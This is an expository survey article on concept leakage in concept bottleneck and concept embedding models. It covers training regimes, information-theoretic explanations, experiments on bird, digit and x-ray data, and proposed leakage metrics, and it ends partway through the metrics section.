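# Concept leakage in concept-based models, and whether reconstruction objectives reduce it

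## Background on concept-based models, leakage and reconstruction

A concept-based model is a neural network that predicts a label using intermediate variables with human-readable names. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it first estimates whether the bird has a striped belly, a hooked beak or black wings, then predicts the species from those estimates. A person can read the estimates as an explanation and correct any that are wrong. An ordinary image classifier predicts the species directly from the pixels, without providing an explanation.

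These variables often contain more information than their names suggest. The variable for "striped belly" may also contain information about the species, other attributes, or the background. Researchers call this concept leakage, and they disagree about how much harm it does and what to do about it. One proposed remedy is to train the model to reconstruct its input image from its internal variables.

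### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its present form. Models that predict attributes before labels go back at least to 2009, but the early ones did not use end-to-end neural networks. The model has two parts. An encoder $g$ maps the input $x$ to $k$ concept estimates, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ maps those estimates to a label, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The model is called a bottleneck because the label predictor receives only the $k$ concept estimates, not $x$ itself.

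Koh and colleagues took their bird photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) dataset, which has 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Crowdworkers with no special knowledge of birds labeled each picture for 312 yes-or-no attributes, and they sometimes disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures were labeled as having black wings, they gave that label to all crow pictures. They then kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species. Because of the vote, every training picture of a species has the same concept labels, regardless of what the picture shows.

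There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns concepts from images while the label predictor separately learns species from the true concept labels, and the two meet only at test time. In sequential training, the encoder comes first and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, errors included. In joint training both parts learn at once, by minimising one loss, summed over the training examples:

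$$L_{\text{joint}} = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

The first term penalises wrong species predictions and the second penalises wrong concept predictions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier that is not trained to match the concept labels. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Only joint training uses the species error to update the encoder, which changes what the encoder outputs for each concept.

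For CUB, Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of test birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training, and 17.5% for a standard network trained without concept labels. Average concept error was about 3% under all three regimes. Joint training therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy with no visible increase in concept error. This could be a good result or a slightly suspicious one, depending on where the extra four points came from.

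Concept-based models also differ in what the encoder passes to the label predictor. For each concept, the encoder produces a real-valued score, called a logit, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. A soft concept is the logit or the probability itself, while a hard concept is the probability rounded to 0 or 1. In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor receives logits. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) stress in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* that soft values convey the encoder's uncertainty, which sometimes helps to predict the label. But soft values can also carry other information. For example, the label predictor can treat probabilities of 0.93 and 0.71 differently, even though both round to "striped".

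### Interventions, missing concepts and concept embeddings

In an intervention, someone who notices that the encoder has the wing colour wrong replaces the estimate with the true value and runs the label predictor again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by taking the true values from the dataset's labels instead of from an expert. On CUB, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. The label predictor expected logits, so they set each corrected attribute's logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of attributes.

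Interventions also test whether a model uses its concepts as their names suggest. In a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the same group trained a joint model that put so little weight on the concepts that its concept estimates drifted from the true values. Replacing those estimates with the true values made the model's predictions slightly worse.

All this assumes that the concepts are enough to determine the label. A concept set is complete if it contains all the information in the input about the label. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, where they asked how well one can recover a trained network's prediction from concept scores alone. Later work mostly applies the idea to the true label instead.

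Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, treat the 112 CUB attributes as complete. The majority vote gives every bird of a species the same attribute list, so the list identifies the species as long as no two species share one. For the incomplete case, they built a task from CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. Eight yes-or-no attributes define 256 classes, but the model gets concept labels for only six, and knowing those six perfectly still leaves four possible classes. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that most real data are similarly incomplete, because labelling is expensive and it is hard to list in advance every concept a task will need.

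One workaround is a side channel, an unlabelled path that carries information to the label predictor without passing through the named concepts. Koh and colleagues considered this but saw that correcting a single concept would no longer isolate it, because the side channel may carry the same concept in another form.

The concept embedding model keeps all the information attached to named concepts, but represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. For concept $i$ the network computes from the image a vector $\hat{c}_i^{+}$ for "present", a vector $\hat{c}_i^{-}$ for "absent", and a probability $\hat{p}_i$, and passes on the mixture

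$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}$$

An intervention sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which swaps in the right vector. On CUB each vector has 16 entries, so the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. The network computes both vectors separately for each image, so two white-winged birds can have quite different vectors for "has white wings". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for that concept lie close together for birds of the same species. They consider this a richer representation of the concept, but one could equally say that the vectors for white wings contain a good deal of information about species.

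### What leakage is and why it matters

Concept leakage is information in a learned concept variable beyond what the concept's true value carries. For example, an encoder's "striped belly" output might be near 0.95 for one striped species and near 0.80 for another. Both outputs mean "yes" and concept accuracy is perfect, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the two species apart. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reported leakage in jointly trained models. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) then found it even when the encoder was trained without the task labels.

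Leakage matters because the explanation shown to the user no longer gives the full reason for the prediction. Every item in "black wings, black beak, large, therefore raven" may be accurate while the prediction rests partly on something else. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example: a predicted probability of "increased tremors" can be highly indicative of Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease are not strongly correlated in the data, and a doctor who trusted the concept's name would wrongly infer a strong link between them. Leakage can also harm interventions, since replacing a predicted 0.80 with 1 removes any extra information the 0.80 carried. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that when concepts are missing, no concept-based model can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. That is a fair point about incomplete concept sets, but it doesn't apply when the set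 is complete and the variables still leak.

### Entropy and mutual information

Measuring how much a variable leaks requires a unit of information. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0 bits, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. The general formula is $H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes.

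Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

Here $H(A \mid B)$ is the average uncertainty about $A$ that remains once $B$ is known. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin after it is tossed and reports the result. If the friend is always right, the report carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the report carries 0.53 bits. If the friend looked at a different coin, the report carries 0 bits about this one.

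Conditional mutual information, $I(A;B \mid C)$, is the information $B$ adds about $A$ for someone who already knows $C$. For example, a second friend who only repeats the first friend's report adds 0 bits, however accurate the report was.

A concept set is complete when $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label and $C$ is the true concepts, meaning that the image adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. In the CelebA task, this quantity would be 2 bits if the two missing attributes behaved like fair coins independent of the other six and were visible in every image. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage similarly, as $I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C)$, where $\hat{C}$ stands for the soft concepts and $C$ now stands for the hard ones. This is the information about the label that the soft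 concepts carry beyond their rounded values.

### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a compressed version. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called the code, and a decoder turns the code into an image $\hat{x}$. Training minimises a reconstruction loss, typically the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, as in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021). It needs no labels because the image is its own target. The code ends up holding whatever information helps most to reconstruct the image. A pixel-by-pixel loss can therefore favour a large patch of sky over a small stripe above a bird's eye, which covers fewer pixels.

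Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, in which the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. For each entry $j$ of the code it gives a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the decoder works from a random draw. In the form that training minimises, the loss is

$$L_{\text{VAE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

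The first term is the reconstruction term, which is small when the decoder assigns high probability to the original image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$ for this image differs from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution in each entry of $z$. If the encoder's distribution is also normal in each entry, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, this term equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1)$.

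Kingma and Welling describe the KL term as a regulariser, but it also limits how much the code stores. An encoder that ignored the image and always gave mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would incur no KL cost, and its code would be pure noise. To record something about a particular image, the encoder has to shift a mean or shrink a standard deviation, and either change raises the cost. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, for instance, costs about 5.5 bits. Averaged over all images, the term satisfies

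$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(X;Z) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average cost is always at least as large as the information that the code holds about the image. The two halves of the loss therefore pull against each other: better reconstruction calls for more information in the code, and the KL term charges for it.

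### Why reconstruction could cut either way

There is a decent argument that adding a decoder and a reconstruction term to a concept bottleneck model should make its concepts more faithful. Any internal variable that separates species can lower the species loss, whatever that variable means, but the decoder has to reconstruct the image of the bird. A "striped belly" variable that follows the stripes would seem more useful for reconstruction than one that actually encodes the species. The reconstruction term also needs no concept labels, which are scarce.

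Counting bits suggests that a reconstruction objective would instead encourage leakage. Each of the 200 CUB species has one fixed list of attributes, so the true concepts carry at most about 7.6 bits. The photographs that Koh and colleagues fed to their encoder measure 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. The bird's pose, the light and the branch it sits on appear in the photograph but not in the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this remaining information nuisances. Once a decoder has used all it can from the true concepts, it can improve further only if the concept variables also carry nuisances, which is the definition of leakage.

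The effect of a reconstruction objective on leakage presumably depends heavily on details such as whether the decoder can get the background from other variables, and whether something like a KL term limits the information the concept variables can hold. Whether the objective leads a model to the concepts its designers intended is also a separate question from whether it removes extra information from the concept variables or adds to it. For example, a variable could track belly stripes perfectly and still encode the colour of the sky in small differences in its value.

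## How concepts come to carry extra information

Small differences in a concept's value can hold a lot of information. Suppose a concept $c$ and a label $y$ are independent fair coins. The true concept then carries no information about the label, and a model that used only the true concept would get the label right half the time. Now suppose the encoder produces these outputs:

| True concept $c$ | Label $y$ | Encoder output | Rounded output |
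|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The rounded output always matches the true concept, so concept accuracy is 100%. But outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 occur only when the label is 1, and outputs of 0.8 and 0.1 only when it is 0. A label predictor that learns this code gets every label right. The output carries 2 bits, one about the concept and one about the label, but the concept's name describes only the first. In the earlier notation, $I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) = 1$ bit.

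### Why training produces such codes

Joint training rewards this code. The usual concept loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the encoder gives the correct answer. An encoder that always outputs 0.9 for a present concept and 0.1 for an absent one has an average concept loss of 0.105. Its label predictor can do no better than chance, which adds a label loss of 0.693. The encoder in the table has a slightly higher concept loss, 0.164, because 0.8 and 0.2 are less confident than 0.9 and 0.1, but its label loss can fall almost to zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the joint loss can drop from about 0.80 to about 0.16.

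The leaky encoder keeps its advantage until $\lambda$ reaches about 12, and it could keep it at higher values by moving its outputs closer to 0 and 1. Outputs of 0.999, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.001 would encode the same information with a concept loss below 0.006.

With a single concept, the label predictor has to be fairly flexible to read the code, because the label alternates as the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With two concepts, a weighted sum is enough. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If the encoder rates fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, the label predictor only has to compare the two numbers.

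In sequential training, the encoder never receives the label loss, so it isn't rewarded for encoding extra information about the label, but its outputs still differ between pictures with the same concept value. A real encoder's outputs don't quite reach 0 or 1, and the gap depends on the picture. If the birds of one species have mottled feathers that look faintly like stripes, their "striped" outputs will be a little higher whether or not they have stripes. The table shows this pattern, which arose without any training on the label. The label predictor then trains on these outputs and can learn to use the pattern.

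Independent training uses the same encoder, so the predicted concept values contain the same differences. However, its label predictor was trained only on true concept values of 0 and 1, so it could not learn that 0.9 and 0.8 go with different labels.

### The early demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. Using 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, they trained a separate joint model on each concept to predict the arthritis grade. These models had root mean square errors between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for predictors trained on the true value of each concept. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so one concept was nearly as good as ten. A single concept probably couldn't predict the grade this well unless its learned value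 also carried information about the other concepts or the grade itself.

They concluded that sequential training performed about as well as the true concepts and so did not share the problem. But in their own figures, the sequential model had a lower error than the true concepts in nine of the ten cases (0.61 against 0.70 in one of them) and tied in the tenth. In hindsight, this looks like a milder case of the same problem.

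The same group also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, to examine where in the picture the concepts came from. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg color", none of the three methods picked out the leg. This is weaker evidence of leakage than the x-ray result. The maps looked much the same for joint and independent models, and the group suspected that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. A simpler explanation is that the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same leg-colour label, so an encoder can predict leg colour by recognising the species from any part of the body.

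Saliency applied to the label predictor shows which concepts matter for predicting each species. The sequential model's saliency scores were moderately similar to those of a predictor trained on true concepts ($R^2 = 0.47$, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the joint model's were less similar ($R^2 = 0.24$).

Mahinpei and colleagues then built a case in which the true concept values could not help. They used a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits that had equal numbers of odd and even digits and no fours or fives. The task was to predict whether a digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values carried 0 bits of information and allowed at most 50% accuracy. A model trained sequentially, with probabilities as the concept values, reached 69% accuracy on new digits.

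Their explanation is that the encoder's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it also records where the image sits among the other digits. The first principal component of the images, the direction in which they vary most, had a correlation of −0.72 with the "four" output and −0.67 with the "five" output. That component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Later researchers reused the digit task to test a model trained with a reconstruction objective.

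Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts, since fours and fives look like other digits and so might not be truly irrelevant. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as being on one side of a plane. Using only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, they added more of these concepts and the soft outputs became better at predicting whether a digit was odd or even, with accuracy approaching the 99% that a similar network reached from the pixels directly.

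### Three mitigations that failed

The digit experiment is evidence against one natural fix, keeping the encoder from training on the label. Mahinpei and colleagues tested two other fixes.

One proposed remedy was to add an unlabelled variable to the bottleneck, in the hope that it would capture whatever the named concepts lack. The experiment used points with three independent coordinates and defined three concepts, each indicating whether one coordinate was positive. The label was whether at least two of the three were positive. The true values of two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy, because they determine the label when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise leave both labels equally likely. (The paper puts the ceiling at about 83%, which seems to be a slip, since its own predictor trained on the two true concepts reached 75%.) A joint model with only those two concepts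 exceeded 90%.

To find where the missing information was, they tried to predict each concept from each variable and measured the results by AUC. This is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher value than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two labelled variables predicted the missing third concept with AUCs of about 0.75. After they added an unlabelled variable, the AUCs were still 0.68 and 0.69. Even when all three concepts had labels, each variable predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

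They also report that the unlabelled variable did not learn the missing concept, with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. An AUC near 0 means that a variable tracks the concept with its sign reversed, so the variable may have learned the concept in some of those runs. For that reason, I would give the number less weight than they do if the results for the named variables didn't support the same conclusion.

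The other fix was concept whitening, which rotates a layer of the network so that each named concept lies along its own axis and the axes are uncorrelated. They trained such a model to tell whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4, with axes for "is a 1" and "is a 2" but none for "is a 3". In one reported run, the model passed all the purity checks the method's inventors had proposed, but a small network could still predict any of the three concepts from any single axis with over 95% accuracy.

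This happens for two reasons. First, each "axis" in an image network is a grid of values, but the purity checks reduce it to one number. Second, uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, if $A$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, $A^2$ is uncorrelated with $A$ but completely determined by it. The leak also distorted the explanation. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for the label, but the final layer gave them weights of 0.874 and 0.056.

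### Whether hard concepts leak more than soft ones

In the random-plane experiment, soft concepts always predicted the label better than hard ones, and Mahinpei and colleagues attribute all the problems they observed to the flexibility of soft values. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, credit them with the opposite finding, that hard concepts cause significantly more leakage than soft ones.

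The mistake may come from a remark in the same experiment that even hard random concepts carry more information about the data than one might expect. They do, because enough arbitrary yes-no facts about an image will identify the digit. But this isn't leakage in the sense of information beyond the concept's true value, since the hard concepts in that experiment were the true values.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that hard models cannot leak by definition, because the encoder is trained without the label and passes on only 0s and 1s. This is nearly right, but the encoder's mistakes can still depend on the label, for instance if it wrongly predicts stripes more often on one species than on another. However, a label predictor trained on true concepts has not learned to use those mistakes.

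### Missing concepts and inflexible predictors

Soft models often predict labels better than hard ones. Havasi and colleagues found that the extra accuracy makes up for an incomplete concept set and a concept predictor that is too inflexible.

An incomplete concept set is the more obvious of the two causes. If the concepts don't determine the label, the encoder can lower the label loss by putting the missing information into the variables it has. Parisini and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets and two real ones (the CUB birds and skin lesion images). They removed enough concepts that the accuracy of a predictor given the true values of the rest fell from essentially perfect to between 66% and 84%. They measured leakage with two scores, one for excess information about the label and one for excess information about other concepts. Across the five datasets and three levels of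 concept supervision, the models with missing concepts leaked more than those with the full set in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The inflexible concept predictor is a problem even when the concept set is complete. A standard encoder predicts each concept separately, so it can't express that two concepts exclude each other. For example, suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that has either fur or scales. The encoder gives each a probability of 0.5, which implies a one-in-four chance that the animal has both if the concepts are treated as independent. A label predictor that receives these soft values can learn that the pair means "one or the other", but a hard model can't pass that information on.

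Havasi and colleagues tested this on CUB, where the attributes are complete. They replaced the encoder with an autoregressive one, which predicts each concept from the image and the concepts already predicted. This raised their hard model's label accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%, about one percentage point below the best soft model. Most of the soft model's advantage on CUB therefore seems to come from relations between concepts that the standard encoder cannot represent.

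Their figures also show that labels can stay accurate even when the predicted concepts are rarely all correct. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight that Koh and colleagues used, predicted the right species in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1% of them. The average concept error of about 3% partly explains this, since it amounts to more than three wrong attributes per photograph. Still, the autoregressive model got all 112 right in 81.4% of photographs.

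Parisini and colleagues studied the other half of the model, the label predictor. Designers often make it linear so that people can read its weights, but many labels are not linear functions of the concepts. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true concepts can express this, but the encoder can make the label linearly predictable by adjusting its logits. It can output 5 for a concept that is present alone, 1 for each concept when both are present, and −1 for any absent concept. Every sign is correct, so concept accuracy is perfect, and the two logits sum to 4 when the label is 1 and to either 2 or −2 when it is 0. A linear predictor can then recover the label with a threshold at 3, because the logit for a present concept also reveals whether the other concept is present.

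Parisini and colleagues found that label predictors too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, and that strong concept supervision generally did not make up for it. A missing concept also lowers accuracy and increases leakage, so the scores can't be used to distinguish the two problems. They therefore recommend first training several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If accuracy stays low however flexible the predictor is, concepts are missing.

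### Weak supervision and expressive variables

Parisini and colleagues also trained both soft models, which pass on probabilities, and logit models at low, intermediate and high values of $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but levelled off above zero, at a minimum that depended on the kind of model. Above about $\lambda = 10$, training focused so heavily on the concepts that label accuracy dropped or leakage rose again.

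The minimum leakage was higher for logit models than for soft ones, and raising $\lambda$ reduced it less. At low $\lambda$ this difference disappeared, and both kinds leaked heavily. The opening example suggests why logit models leak more. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same, and both have a very small concept loss, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9, a gap that any label predictor can use.

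Mahinpei and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a sequential model. In a synthetic task with three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. When the encoder's outputs could take any value, they predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% possible from the raw features. When a sigmoid restricted the outputs to between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. Both versions used the same data and concepts, so the difference came only from the form of the output.

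Concept embedding models are the extreme case, since each concept is a whole vector and the concept loss applies only to the probability attached to it. Parisini and colleagues found that label accuracy in these models rose with the amount of label information in the vectors and had no clear relation to concept accuracy. Stronger concept supervision reduces the information that one concept carries about another in ordinary bottlenecks, but it increased this information in the embedding models. These measurements are only valid for comparing embedding models with one another, because estimates of mutual information become biased as vectors get longer and so are not comparable with estimates for concepts represented by single numbers.

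### Side channels that repeat the concepts

A side channel should make the named concepts less likely to carry extra information, because it can carry whatever they lack. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, studied what happens when the side channel also carries information about the concepts. They call the side channel the "residual" and this problem concept-residual leakage. Even if the named concepts carry no extra information, the label predictor can get the concept information from the side channel and predict the label largely without them.

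To isolate the effect, they trained the label predictor on true concepts, so that it could not learn to exploit leaks in the concept variables. They then replaced the concepts at test time, either with the true values or with the predictions for a different, randomly chosen picture. A model that relies on its concepts should collapse when they belong to another bird. The accuracies on CUB were:

| What the label predictor receives | Plain bottleneck | With a side channel |
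|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts | 75% | 79% |
| True concepts | 99% | 93% |
| Concepts from another picture | 2% | 75% |
| Predicted concepts, random side channel | n/a | 4% |

The model with a side channel lost only four points of accuracy when given the wrong bird's concepts, but nearly all of its accuracy when the side channel was scrambled. The CUB concepts are complete, meaning they are enough to identify the species, so the side channel must largely duplicate information the concepts already provide.

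The model in the table improves from 79% to 93% when it receives true concepts, even though it barely depends on the concepts it predicts. Improvement after correction therefore can't rule out this kind of leakage. This complicates a more optimistic result from Havasi and colleagues, who built a side channel of up to 100 binary variables and found that correcting the named concepts still improved predictions. They took this as an answer to the worry that a side channel would make interventions useless. Their design differs from the one in the table, and they did not report a test with random concepts, so we don't know whether their model would have passed one.

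### Large concept sets

Concepts can also leak information because there are many of them. Many recent models replace concept labels with a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors of the same length $d$. Each concept is a phrase, and its value for an image is the dot product of the phrase and image vectors. If $z$ is the image vector and the rows of a matrix $T$ are the phrase vectors, the concept values are $s = Tz$.

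With at least $d$ phrases whose vectors point in independent directions, nothing is lost in this step. The image vector can be computed back from the concept values as $z = T^{+}s$, where $T^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $T$. Any linear classifier with weights $w$ on the image vector then has an exact equivalent on the concepts:

$$w^\top z = (w^\top T^{+})\,s$$

This does not depend on what the phrases mean, and random vectors almost always point in independent directions. Wang and Paschke (2026) state in a proposition in *Concept Flow Models* that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in the original space, one can also separate them with high probability from random concepts, once the number of concepts is proportional to $d$.

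They tested this with phrases made of one to five random dictionary words, using a version of CLIP with $d = 512$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 64 nonsense phrases gave 90% accuracy, compared with about 95% for a linear classifier on the full image vectors. Far fewer than 512 phrases were therefore enough, presumably because separating ten classes takes only a few directions.

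In a comparison with 60 phrases, meaningful concepts written by a language model gave 90.9% accuracy and random ones gave 89.2%. The gap was wider on CUB, with 200 species and 400 phrases, where accuracy was 65.1% with meaningful concepts and 52.2% with random ones. High accuracy on an easy task is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its concepts in the way their names suggest.

This makes an incomplete concept set harder to fix. Adding concepts may represent the missing information explicitly, but each added soft variable can also carry information that none of the concepts describe.

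## How leakage is measured

Researchers have proposed many measures of leakage, and the same model can score high on one and zero on another. This is partly because researchers use "leakage" to mean three different things.

### Three senses of leakage

Leakage usually means excess information about the label. In the four-value example from the previous section, the outputs 0.9 and 0.8 both mean the concept is present, but they go with different labels.

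Leakage can also mean that one concept's output carries excess information about other concepts. For example, a "striped belly" output might be slightly higher for birds with hooked beaks. Parisini and colleagues point out that this can benefit the model, because the label predictor can use the stripe output to infer the beak shape when the beak estimate is poor. Some shared information is legitimate, since stripes and hooked beaks may go together in real birds. A leakage score therefore has to subtract the information that the true concepts share.

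The third sense of leakage concerns factors that stay fixed during training and vary only at test time. Suppose every training photograph shows a bird in summer, and the "white belly" output rises when there is snow on the ground. The output then carries information about the season, but nobody could discover this from the training photographs, or from test photographs taken in the same summer, because a factor that never varies has an entropy of 0 bits and no variable can carry information about it. Measuring this kind of leakage requires data in which the factor varies.

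A remedy for one kind of leakage may not work for another. Rounding the outputs to 0 and 1 destroys the four-value code, but a rounded "white belly" output can still flip from 0 to 1 in the snow. Similarly, a training penalty on label information does not apply to information about a concept unrelated to the label.

In practice, the first two kinds often occur together. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) trained joint models to sort illustrated news articles into categories. Concepts with more excess information about the category also shared more excess information with other concepts, and the concepts that the models detected worst leaked the most information about the category.

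### Scores based on label accuracy

Surplus accuracy is the simplest score. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the amount by which a model's label accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor from the true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{model}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{optimal}},\; 0\big)$$

In the four-value example, the model gets every label right while the true concept allows only 50% accuracy, so the surplus is 50 percentage points. Models with side channels are an exception because they can legitimately exceed the best accuracy the true concepts allow.

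Researchers know the best possible predictor only when they generated the data themselves. For real data, they have to train a predictor on the true concepts and hope it comes close. The score can also miss leakage that compensates for errors in the concept estimates. If those errors lower a model's accuracy by ten points and leaked information restores eight, the surplus is zero.

The MNIST experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues suggests a different approach, which is to check whether concepts that are irrelevant to the label can still predict it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, extended this idea to the whole bottleneck with a score called LEAK. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train two linear classifiers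 to predict the label from the first $\ell$ concepts, one using the model's outputs and one using the true values. They compare the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found:

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{k\,Z}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\big(F_1^{\text{outputs}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\; 0\big)$$

Here $Z$ is 1 minus the average of $F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$, which makes the maximum score 1. When $\ell$ is small, the classifiers receive only the least relevant concepts, so a large gap means the model's outputs for these concepts contain label information that their true values lack.

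LEAK depends on what a linear classifier can use. On the four-value code, a single threshold classifies at most three of the four outputs correctly, so LEAK stays below 1 even though the code fully determines the label. The ranking also uses correlation, which misses concepts that predict the label only in combination. If the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, neither concept correlates with the label, but together they determine it.

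### Predicting one concept from another

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the oracle impurity score (OIS), which measures excess information about other concepts. For each pair of concepts, a small network tries to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the learned variable for concept $i$. A second network does the same from the true value of concept $i$. Each set of results forms a $k \times k$ table of AUCs, written $\pi(\hat{c},c)$ for the learned variables and $\pi(c,c)$ for the true values, and the score is

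$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat{c},c) - \pi(c,c)\big\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm on the right is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A useful AUC lies between 0.5 and 1, so each entry can differ by at most 0.5, and the score would be 1 if every entry differed by that much. A companion metric, the niche impurity score (NIS), measures how well a group of variables that excludes concept $j$'s own variable can predict concept $j$.

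Parisini and colleagues found that OIS was well above zero for hard models, which should have no leakage, and about as high as it was for some soft models that leaked heavily. It also varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model, because each computation trains new networks. One likely reason for the high values is that the norm squares the differences, so they can't cancel out. Random errors in the AUCs raise the score, and so does a concept the model has simply learned badly. NIS did worse: it was very high for hard models and correlated negatively with leakage.

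### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues based their own scores on mutual information. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept $i$ is the information that its learned variable carries about the label, minus the information that its true value carries, as a share of the label's entropy:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\big(I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y),\; 0\big)$$

Interconcept leakage (ICL) compares how much two learned variables share with how much the two true concepts share:

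$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(N(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - N(c_i,c_j),\; 0\big)$$

Here $N(A,B)$ is the mutual information $I(A;B)$ divided by $\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}$, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

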